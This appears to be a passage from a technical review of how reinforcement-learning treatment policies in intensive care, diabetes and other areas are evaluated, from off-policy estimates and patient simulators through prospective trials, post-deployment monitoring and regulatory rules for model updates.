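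They concluded that none of the five estimators could be trusted to predict performance. This is discouraging because the test was easier than real life. The trials were larger than most hospital datasets, the treatment courses were short, and randomisation ruled out the hidden confounding found in ordinary records. However, the test covered only one family of artificial diseases, and an estimator might do better on an illness whose state doctors can measure directly.

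Predicting a policy's value is harder than ranking policies. If the true values of three policies are 5, 6 and 7 and the estimates are 8, 9 and 10, a hospital will still choose the best of the three. But if its clinicians achieve 7.5, the hospital will wrongly conclude that all three policies beat them. A study that reports only a correct ranking has not shown that the top-ranked policy is better than current care.

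*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* compared fitted Q-evaluation with live tests in a simulator, using 50 training runs for each combination of algorithm and dataset. Fitted Q-evaluation failed to detect the harm from resampling. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because it affected every run.

Even a perfect estimator measures a policy only by the reward that researchers choose. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much this matters for ventilator settings in patients with severe COVID-19. They trained 69,120 models on 1,118 admissions. With and without a rule that allowed only small changes of setting, these models gave 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 scored well under the reward used in training. When the researchers changed the balance between short-term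 goals, such as oxygenation, and final outcomes, such as survival, 44% of these high-scoring policies did poorly.

This test is easy to run, and any policy whose success depends on one arbitrary weight is suspect. The surviving policies may still have scored well by luck, since all the evaluations used the same small set of admissions to choose among more than a hundred thousand candidates. Finding out would require a fresh set of patients.

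### VentPilot's extra days

These questions apply to VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. It learned from records of past treatment and took intensive-care specialists' preferences into account. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 for development, 283 for validation at Seoul National University Hospital, and 1,011 for external validation at the Mayo Clinic.

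Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first four weeks when a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. A gain of several days would matter a great deal to patients, but these patients were not assigned to care guided by VentPilot, so the difference may have other causes. The Seoul group, which had the larger difference, was also the smaller of the two.

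Invented numbers show how such a difference could arise from advice that does nothing. Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill and have 20 ventilator-free days on average, and the rest are severely ill and have 8. Care resembles the advice for 70% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones, perhaps because stable patients need few changes and everyone agrees on what to do. The two averages are then

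$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 8 = 16.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 8 = 11.6,$$

a difference of 4.8 days.

Lee and colleagues weighted their comparison to adjust for measured differences between patients, which would remove this effect if the records fully captured severity. Nonalgorithmic points out that a clinician may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. A patient's later course can also influence agreement, since someone who recovers quickly soon needs only routine settings. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but its result is in units of reward and relies on the same records. A randomised trial could show whether the advice itself adds ventilator-free days.

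Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain other promising results. *ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, describes the OVISS study, which used reinforcement learning to time the start of vasopressin, a vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study projected lower mortality under the model's timing, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). But the guide gives this result an E-value of only 1.46 (Rhee's stroke result has one of about 18), and severity of illness could easily be that strongly related to both treatment and death. The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it reflects only chance.

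### Looking below the average

Even an accurate average can hide harm to some patients, so an analyst should also estimate results for separate groups. For a drug that the kidneys remove, it is natural to group patients by age, kidney function and initial severity of illness. Clinicians should choose the groups before anyone sees the results. In 20 comparisons where there is no real harm, tests at the 5% significance level will produce one false alarm on average, and an analyst who chooses groups afterwards can also pick ones with reassuring results.

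Each group needs its own effective sample size and interval. Suppose a group has 400 patients but an effective sample size of 40, and a tenth of the patients, after weighting, suffer a serious complication. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 4 and 23%. Even if none had a complication, the rate could still be as high as 7%, so the result would not rule out harm. To calculate intervals, the analyst can resample whole patients with replacement and repeat the full estimate each time, including the treatment probabilities. Resampling single visits would wrongly treat repeated readings from one patient as if they came from different patients.

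Checking results by named group may overlook patients who are unusual in a combination of ways. The analyst can therefore sort the test patients by their distance from the training data, for example by how far each one is from the nearest 50 training patients on standardised measurements. If results worsen steadily from the nearest fifth to the farthest, the hospital can use that trend to set a distance beyond which the policy defers. In the farthest fifth, there may be almost no matching patients for reweighting, and a patient model is least reliable, so the analyst may have to report the result as "unknown".

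Another useful number is the average outcome in the worst tenth:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid G \leq q_{0.1}\,\big],$$

where $q_{0.1}$ is the outcome that only a tenth of patients fall below. With weighted records, the analyst sorts patients by outcome, adds up their weights from the bottom until they reach 10% of the total, and averages those outcomes. In the example with an effective sample of 12, the worst tenth is about one patient.

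The tenth of patients with the worst outcomes under a policy may not include the patients it harmed. Suppose the healthiest tenth of patients would score 80 under present care and everyone else would score 50. A new policy lowers the healthiest tenth to 60 and raises the others to 55. The score of the worst tenth rises from 50 to 55, although one patient in ten has lost 20 points. Splitting the results by patients' initial health would reveal the loss.

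Researchers who publish results by patient group often look for gains. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) found that some learned policies in a patient simulator met guidelines for removing the breathing tube better than doctors did, especially for the most severely ill patients. A simulator's errors could also do the most damage to these patients, so a large gain for them needs a particularly careful check.

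### Better on average in Alzheimer's disease

*ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026) reports a good average but gives an incomplete account of the patients behind it. The paper builds a simulator of Alzheimer's disease from 12,984 visits by 1,905 people. A policy chooses among 17 medication options every six months for up to 11 years, and its reward is the change in a memory score. Each policy starts with the same 1,000 simulated patients. The table gives results for three policies: the best learned policy, a network trained to imitate clinicians, and no medication. The last column divides the total reward by the reward per visit.

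| Policy | Total reward | Reward per visit | Final memory score | Implied visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medication | −17.81 | −0.95 | −1.53 | 19 |
| Imitated clinicians | −13.72 | −0.73 | −1.36 | 19 |
| Best learned policy | 3.38 | 0.27 | −0.46 | 13 |

Brady and Yeh report that some patients with impaired memory did no better under the learned policy than under the imitated clinicians. They illustrate this variation with two simulated patients and suggest that biological subtypes of the disease may explain it. They do not give the share of patients who did worse, though it would be easy to count in the simulator because every policy started from the same patients. Subtypes would be a natural way to divide the results.

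The last column suggests that the learned policy's courses were a third shorter, which may have inflated its advantage. The simulator ends a course, with a reward of zero, if any measurement strays more than three standard deviations from the training average. Brady and Yeh chose zero to avoid rewarding or punishing a policy for the simulator's failures. But untreated patients lose about 0.95 in reward per visit, so ending early avoids later losses. If the learned policy's courses really were shorter, its final memory scores also come from an earlier stage of the illness. This can't explain the whole advantage, because the reward per visit is higher as well, but the comparison needs courses of equal length.

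Brady and Yeh also trained and tested the policies in the same simulator. Its predictions for held-out patients showed no statistically significant difference from their recorded courses, but those courses contain only treatments that people actually took. The reward omits every harm that doesn't affect memory, so a policy could prescribe steroids or anti-inflammatory drugs for years without losing any reward for the fractures or bleeding they can cause.

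### Effectiveness and safety as separate results

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) scores harm and benefit separately. Its sepsis benchmark measures a policy's effectiveness by an organ failure score and its safety by blood lactate throughout the simulated course. Separate scores let a clinician reject a policy solely for a dangerous rise in lactate, which a large enough improvement in organ function could offset in a combined score.

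The simulator runs in continuous time, so it can also reveal danger between decisions. If a patient's lactate is 2 at hour 0 and again at hour 4 but peaks at 5 in between, an evaluation that uses only the values at decision points would include two safe values and miss the peak. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of treatment and the degree of personalisation both materially affected performance. A benchmark with fixed intervals and one average patient can't show these effects.

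The policies for the whole population, and those for clusters of similar patients, are tested on simulators of patients whose data were not used in training. This is better than reusing the training patients, although all the simulators share one basic design. Each patient's model is fitted only to that patient's record, which covers only the doses they received. Its predictions for a very different dose depend on extrapolation and on the physiology built into the model.

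Hargrave and colleagues found that a deep Q network, which has few safeguards against overestimating the value of treatments, earned more reward than implicit Q-learning, a more cautious method, but caused more adverse events. A hospital that compared the two policies only by reward would have chosen the more dangerous one.

### Another hospital, a later year

Most studies divide their patients at random into training and test sets. Both sets then reflect the same hospitals, doctors' habits and years, so a good test result is little evidence of how the policy would perform at a new site.

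In a stricter test, the analyst holds out a whole hospital, trains on the others, and repeats this for each hospital. The results for the worst hospital matter as much as the average. The analyst must estimate the treatment probabilities separately for each hospital. If doctors at one hospital give drug B to 20% of similar patients and doctors at another give it to 60%, a patient who received B has a weight of 5 at the first and 1.7 at the second. Using the wrong hospital's probabilities would triple that patient's weight or cut it to a third.

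Success at a second site is still limited evidence that a policy works. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) describes VentAI, an earlier policy for ventilator settings. Its estimated return was 83.3 in the original data and 84.1 in a separate dataset, against 51.1 for clinicians. The close agreement makes a chance result unlikely. But if doctors everywhere give the most aggressive ventilation to the sickest patients, both datasets will have the same confounding and show the same false gain.

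Splitting the data by calendar time tests for drift. In the earlier example, drug A cured 80% of infections in the early period and 30% in the late one. A random split mixes the periods, so the model predicts a 55% cure rate, which matches the test set. A model trained only on the early period predicts 80%, but the actual rate in the late period is 30%, which reveals the drift. The analyst should leave a gap between the two periods at least as long as the delay of the harm, so that no outcome used in training comes from the test years. If the harm is a stroke up to two years after treatment, the test patients also need two years of follow-up. Past data still can't show changes that the new policy itself would cause.

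These checks fail in different ways, so a hospital needs several of them:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | An estimate that depends on a few patients | Confounding and wrong treatment probabilities |
| Test in a separately built patient model | Gains from exploiting one model's errors | Errors that both models share |
| Several reward weightings | Success under only one definition of a good outcome | Harms that no version of the reward includes |
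| Groups, distance from the data, worst tenth | Harm hidden by a good average | Harm in groups that are too small or that nobody defined |
| Separate safety measures | Danger that a combined score offsets | Harms that nobody measures |
| Held-out hospitals | Dependence on local patients or habits | Bias common to all the hospitals |
| Later years held out | Drift that has already happened | Change that the policy would cause |

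## Testing on patients and monitoring afterwards

Before any patient receives its advice, a policy can pass the checks on past data that make up the first four of six rungs on Zhao's evidence ladder: a clinically sensible formulation, records that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, and stress tests. The fifth rung is a prospective study, which follows patients from the day the software starts running in a hospital. Zhao suggests doing this in steps of increasing risk, from silent running to limited advice to a controlled trial. The sixth is monitoring for as long as the policy stays in use. Passing a higher rung doesn't make up for a gap in a lower one. For example, if the reward leaves out strokes, a five-day trial won't expose the omission.

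### Running without showing the advice

During silent running, the software reads live data and stores its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for such a study in four intensive care units at two NHS trusts. The study aims to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* gives the study's length as a little over 19 months.

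Silent running can reveal differences between live data and the research database. If a nurse draws blood at 2 p.m. and the laboratory reports the lactate at 4 p.m., the database may list the result under 2 p.m., and a policy trained on it will then require a result that isn't available yet. Silent running also shows how many current patients are far from the training data, before anyone acts on the policy's advice. If it lasts two years, the hospital can compare the patient model's forecasts for month 24 with what happened.

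A silent trial can't reveal harm caused by the policy, because every patient still gets the treatment that clinicians choose. Suppose the policy would raise a dialysis patient's dose six times in a row. The system recommends the first increase, but the clinician leaves the dose alone, so the next month's recommendation is for a patient who never had the increase. The trial therefore almost never tests what the policy would recommend after five increases.

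### Advice that clinicians can refuse

In the next stage, clinicians see the advice and decide what to do with it. The MedPath registry entry for a follow-on study of the AI Clinician at two London trusts lists three questions for them: whether the suggested dose seems appropriate, too high or too low; whether they will change their prescription; and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last question may be the most informative about safety, since a clinician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

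Zhao points out that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so patients receive a joint policy that nobody tested on past data. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied how clinicians' discretion changes the effect of bad advice. On the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, their system's recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make with this imperfect advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

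So physicians can correct a lot of poor advice, at least in an experiment where they have time to think. The figures don't show how they would have done without advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which used simulated emergencies, points out that a system meant to improve on current practice will sometimes be right when it disagrees with clinicians. They have to tell those cases from the harmful ones, often without an explanation from the system.

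This stage can catch advice that looks wrong when it is given, including strange doses for unusual patients. It gives little protection against delayed side effects, because a clinician has no reason to refuse an ordinary-looking dose that contributes to a stroke in month 20.

### How many patients it takes to see one case

If a harm strikes a share $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among $n$ patients is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the study needs

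$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

At $p = 1\%$ that is 299 patients, all of whom must stay in the study until after the harm appears. If a quarter drop out before month 20, the hospital has to enrol about 400.

A study needs many more patients to detect harms that affect only out-of-distribution patients. Suppose one patient in a hundred has an unusual response to the drug, and the policy harms a fifth of them. The overall rate of harm is 0.2%, so the study needs about 1,500 patients to have the same chance of seeing at least one case. A study that deliberately recruited patients with the unusual response would need far fewer participants, but nobody knows how to recognise them.

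A single case may also prove nothing, because some dialysis patients have strokes under any treatment. If the usual rate is 1% and the policy doubles it, a randomised trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The ACCORD trial needed more than 10,000 patients to reveal a difference of about this size.

### Sixteen patients on RL-DITR

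The best-known test of model-based reinforcement learning on patients is much smaller. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, an insulin dosing system built from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. A patient model predicts glucose at seven points in the day, and a policy learns doses by interacting with that model. The policy also learns to imitate clinicians' doses, which keeps its own doses within a reasonable range.

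The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.13 millimoles per litre in the main test set and 2.28 in data from elsewhere. These errors are about a third of the width of the target range, which runs from 3.9 to 10.0. The paper also reports that patients whose actual doses were close to those advised had better glucose control, but this association is open to the same doubts as VentPilot's extra ventilator-free days.

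The researchers tested RL-DITR in stages, starting with 40 past cases for which an expert panel had set reference doses. RL-DITR's doses differed from these by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Specialists then reviewed its advice at the bedside of 20 patients. They reviewed it again at least two weeks later and adopted 77.5% of the regimens.

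RL-DITR guided dosing for 16 inpatients for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below the range barely changed (1.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the last), and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, and many of the patients would probably have improved under any competent care, because they were eating hospital meals and had been admitted to get their glucose under control. The result does show that the system can run on a ward without obvious immediate harm. But even if 17% of such patients had severe hypoglycaemia, there would be a 5% chance of no cases in a trial of 16. Five days is also too short to detect the heart attacks, strokes and deaths that made intensive glucose control controversial.

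### What randomised trials have shown so far

Randomisation provides the missing comparison. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 149 inpatients at three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses from either a learned system called iNCDSS or senior physicians. Several of the researchers had worked on RL-DITR, but the paper describes iNCDSS only as AI-based, so the trial is evidence about learned dosing in general but may not be about reinforcement learning.

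Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in range under iNCDSS and 73.6% under the physicians. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, and the whole interval was within that limit, so the system passed. At the lower end of the interval, patients under iNCDSS would spend about 39 fewer minutes in range per day than patients under the physicians. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia.

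The trial provides little evidence about out-of-distribution patients because it excluded many of the people most likely to be in that group: those with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or surgery during their stay. Physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the trial also barely tested whether they would catch a bad one. A later trial, *AI-assisted insulin management for type 2 diabetes patients in hospitals*, is designed to randomise 140 patients on general wards, where illnesses are more varied. That is a sensible next step, but it is fewer than half the patients needed to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1% of patients.

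*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025) reports a longer trial, in which 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either a system that adjusted their doses every week or a simple dose calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c was 0.40 percentage points lower with the system (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). The paper doesn't present the system as reinforcement learning. HbA1c, the trial's main outcome, is also the surrogate that improved in ACCORD while more patients died, although those patients had type 2 diabetes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different technologies, tested against different alternatives for different lengths of time.

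A trial that did use reinforcement learning shows why the control group matters. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose the timing and type of supportive text messages. Other participants received messages at random or only a request to report their mood. Depression scores fell by 25% on average and anxiety scores by 24%, but scores fell in all three groups, and the algorithm gave no overall benefit. In a single-arm trial, the same falls would have looked like a success. The algorithm seemed to help people with mild depression, but the researchers found this only in an analysis they chose afterwards.

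Health apps often use a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision instead of each person. One user can supply hundreds of comparisons, enough to measure whether a message leads to a walk in the next hour. The design is much weaker for delayed harm, because by month 20 every patient has had a mixture of both options and nobody can tell which option caused a stroke. To compare late outcomes, researchers have to keep each patient on one policy throughout the trial.

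A trial of an antibiotic policy may have to randomise whole wards rather than individual patients, because resistance spreads between patients. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between the outcomes of patients on the same ward, such a trial needs about twice as many patients ($1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$) as one that randomises individuals.

None of the insulin trials followed patients for more than 12 weeks. The pilot of adaptive treatment for prostate cancer followed patients for years, but only 17 of them received the adaptive treatment.

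### A harmful rule that looks more accurate

Once a hospital adopts a policy, its new records no longer describe ordinary care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer by keeping it for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from them, even though they would benefit because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

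With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each tumour type, the results could look like this:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 55% | 45% |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises because the patients with the bad forecast now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two patient groups and a treatment that harms neither. They prove that the AUC cannot fall when a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one starts treating only the group with the better forecast.

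A useful model can lose accuracy for the same reason. Suppose a model classes half of patients as high-risk, and without treatment 40% of them would have a heart attack, compared with 10% of the low-risk half. If the hospital starts treating the high-risk patients and their rate drops to 15%, total heart attacks fall by half, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the one that harmed cancer patients.

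In the cancer example, the model predicted 40% survival but only 20% of patients survived, so a calibration check, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would reveal that something had changed. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would then predict 20%, pass the check, and support withholding radiotherapy even more strongly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because deploying it changed no outcomes.

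That work concerns models that predict an outcome under customary care. A patient model that predicts the result of each treatment separately could have avoided the mistake, but only if the records included patients who did not receive radiotherapy. When everyone received it, the records did not satisfy positivity, and any prediction of the outcome without radiotherapy would have been a guess.

Deployment can create the same gap. Suppose drug A really works in 60% of cases and drug B in 50%, but the patient model estimates that A works in only 40%. The policy gives everyone B, new records show B working in 50% of cases, and nothing corrects the estimate for A. If physicians follow advice as often as they did in the iNCDSS trial, they will depart from it in about 11 of 1,000 new decisions. Those 11 are also a biased sample, because the physician had a reason for each departure.

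Where it is ethically acceptable to treat patients either with or without the policy's advice, a hospital can preserve some information by continuing to treat a random share of them without it. This also provides a comparison group from the same months, so the hospital doesn't mistake the effects of a bad flu season for harm caused by the policy. If the share is 10% of 3,000 patients, the comparison group has 300 people.

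### What to watch

Zhao recommends monitoring the treatments a policy recommends, outcomes in each patient group, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. For delayed and out-of-distribution harms, the most useful signals have different blind spots:

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' distance from the training data | New kinds of patients, or a change in how staff record data | Patients who are unusual in something unrecorded |
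| Patient model's error, by length of forecast | Responses to treatment have changed | Errors about treatments nobody gives any more |
| Share of decisions deferred | More unfamiliar patients, or a faulty deferral rule | Confident mistakes |
| Share of advice overridden | Clinicians see a problem the chart omits | Bad advice that clinicians accept out of habit |
| Early outcomes, by patient group | Fast side effects | Strokes, resistance and other late harm |
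| Late outcomes, by patient group | Delayed side effects | Harm to patients who moved away or left care |

To measure the error of long forecasts, the hospital must store each forecast when the model makes it, along with the model's version. Otherwise a retrained model's forecast will replace the one that someone needs to check two years later.

A low override rate, such as 1%, may mean that the software's advice is good or that physicians have stopped reading it. To help tell which, an independent clinician could review a random sample of accepted recommendations, mixed with decisions physicians made on their own, without knowing which came from the software.

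### When to stop

Zhao says that material drift should lead to review, withdrawal of the policy, or a new prospective study. The hospital should set the limits before launch, because after a year of use someone can always argue for waiting. Suppose a complication normally affects 1% of patients, and the rule is to suspend the policy if 7 or more of the first 300 have it. If the policy adds no harm, 3 cases are expected, and the rule gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. The rule detects a tripled risk about 80% of the time, but a doubled risk only about 40% of the time. Lowering the limit catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Checking after every few patients has the same effect, unless the limits allow for repeated checks.

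If the software recommends a dose above an absolute limit, or starts reading a laboratory value in the wrong units, the hospital should stop it that day rather than wait to count more events. The hospital also needs a plan for patients in the middle of treatment, including a protocol for their next dose and someone with the authority to switch them to it. Zhao wants studies to report these arrangements alongside the highest rung the policy has reached.

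Even a well-chosen limit fails when harm comes late, because patients keep starting treatment while the evidence builds up. Suppose a hospital puts 50 new patients a month on a policy that causes a stroke in 1% of them, 20 months after they start. At the one-year review, 600 patients have started and nobody has had a stroke from it. By the end of month 26, 300 patients have been followed for at least 20 months, and 3 strokes are expected among them. By then 1,300 patients have started, so about 10 more strokes may follow among the other 1,000. Stopping the policy will not prevent those strokes if they result from doses already taken.

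The hospital could enroll 300 patients in the first six months and then nobody else until month 26. This would reduce the expected number of strokes from 13 to 3, but if the policy is beneficial, a thousand patients would miss out on it during the pause. The better choice depends on how plausible the late harm is and how large the early benefit is.

Policies that keep learning during use face the same delay. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (2026) describes a pilot of personalised muscle training after prostate surgery. Its algorithm updated the training plan based on whether patients completed their exercises and kept a steady routine. The researchers left urinary leakage out of the reward because it responds late and differently in each patient, and examined it only afterwards. That was a cautious choice for a pilot, but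 in longer use such an algorithm could become steadily better at getting patients to do exercises that don't help them.

### Changing a model already in use

A manufacturer that wants to correct or retrain a deployed model may need the regulator's permission. In the United States, changes that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's guidance on predetermined change control plans describes how a manufacturer can get specific changes authorised in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Such a plan could cover periodic retraining on new records, but generally not a new use for the device.

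The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment, but other substantial changes do. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices, so the EU's medical device law still governs changes to them.

The safety of approving model updates in advance depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan for the radiotherapy model required each new version to have good calibration and a higher AUC on the latest records, the retrained version would pass, and fast-growing tumours would continue to go untreated.
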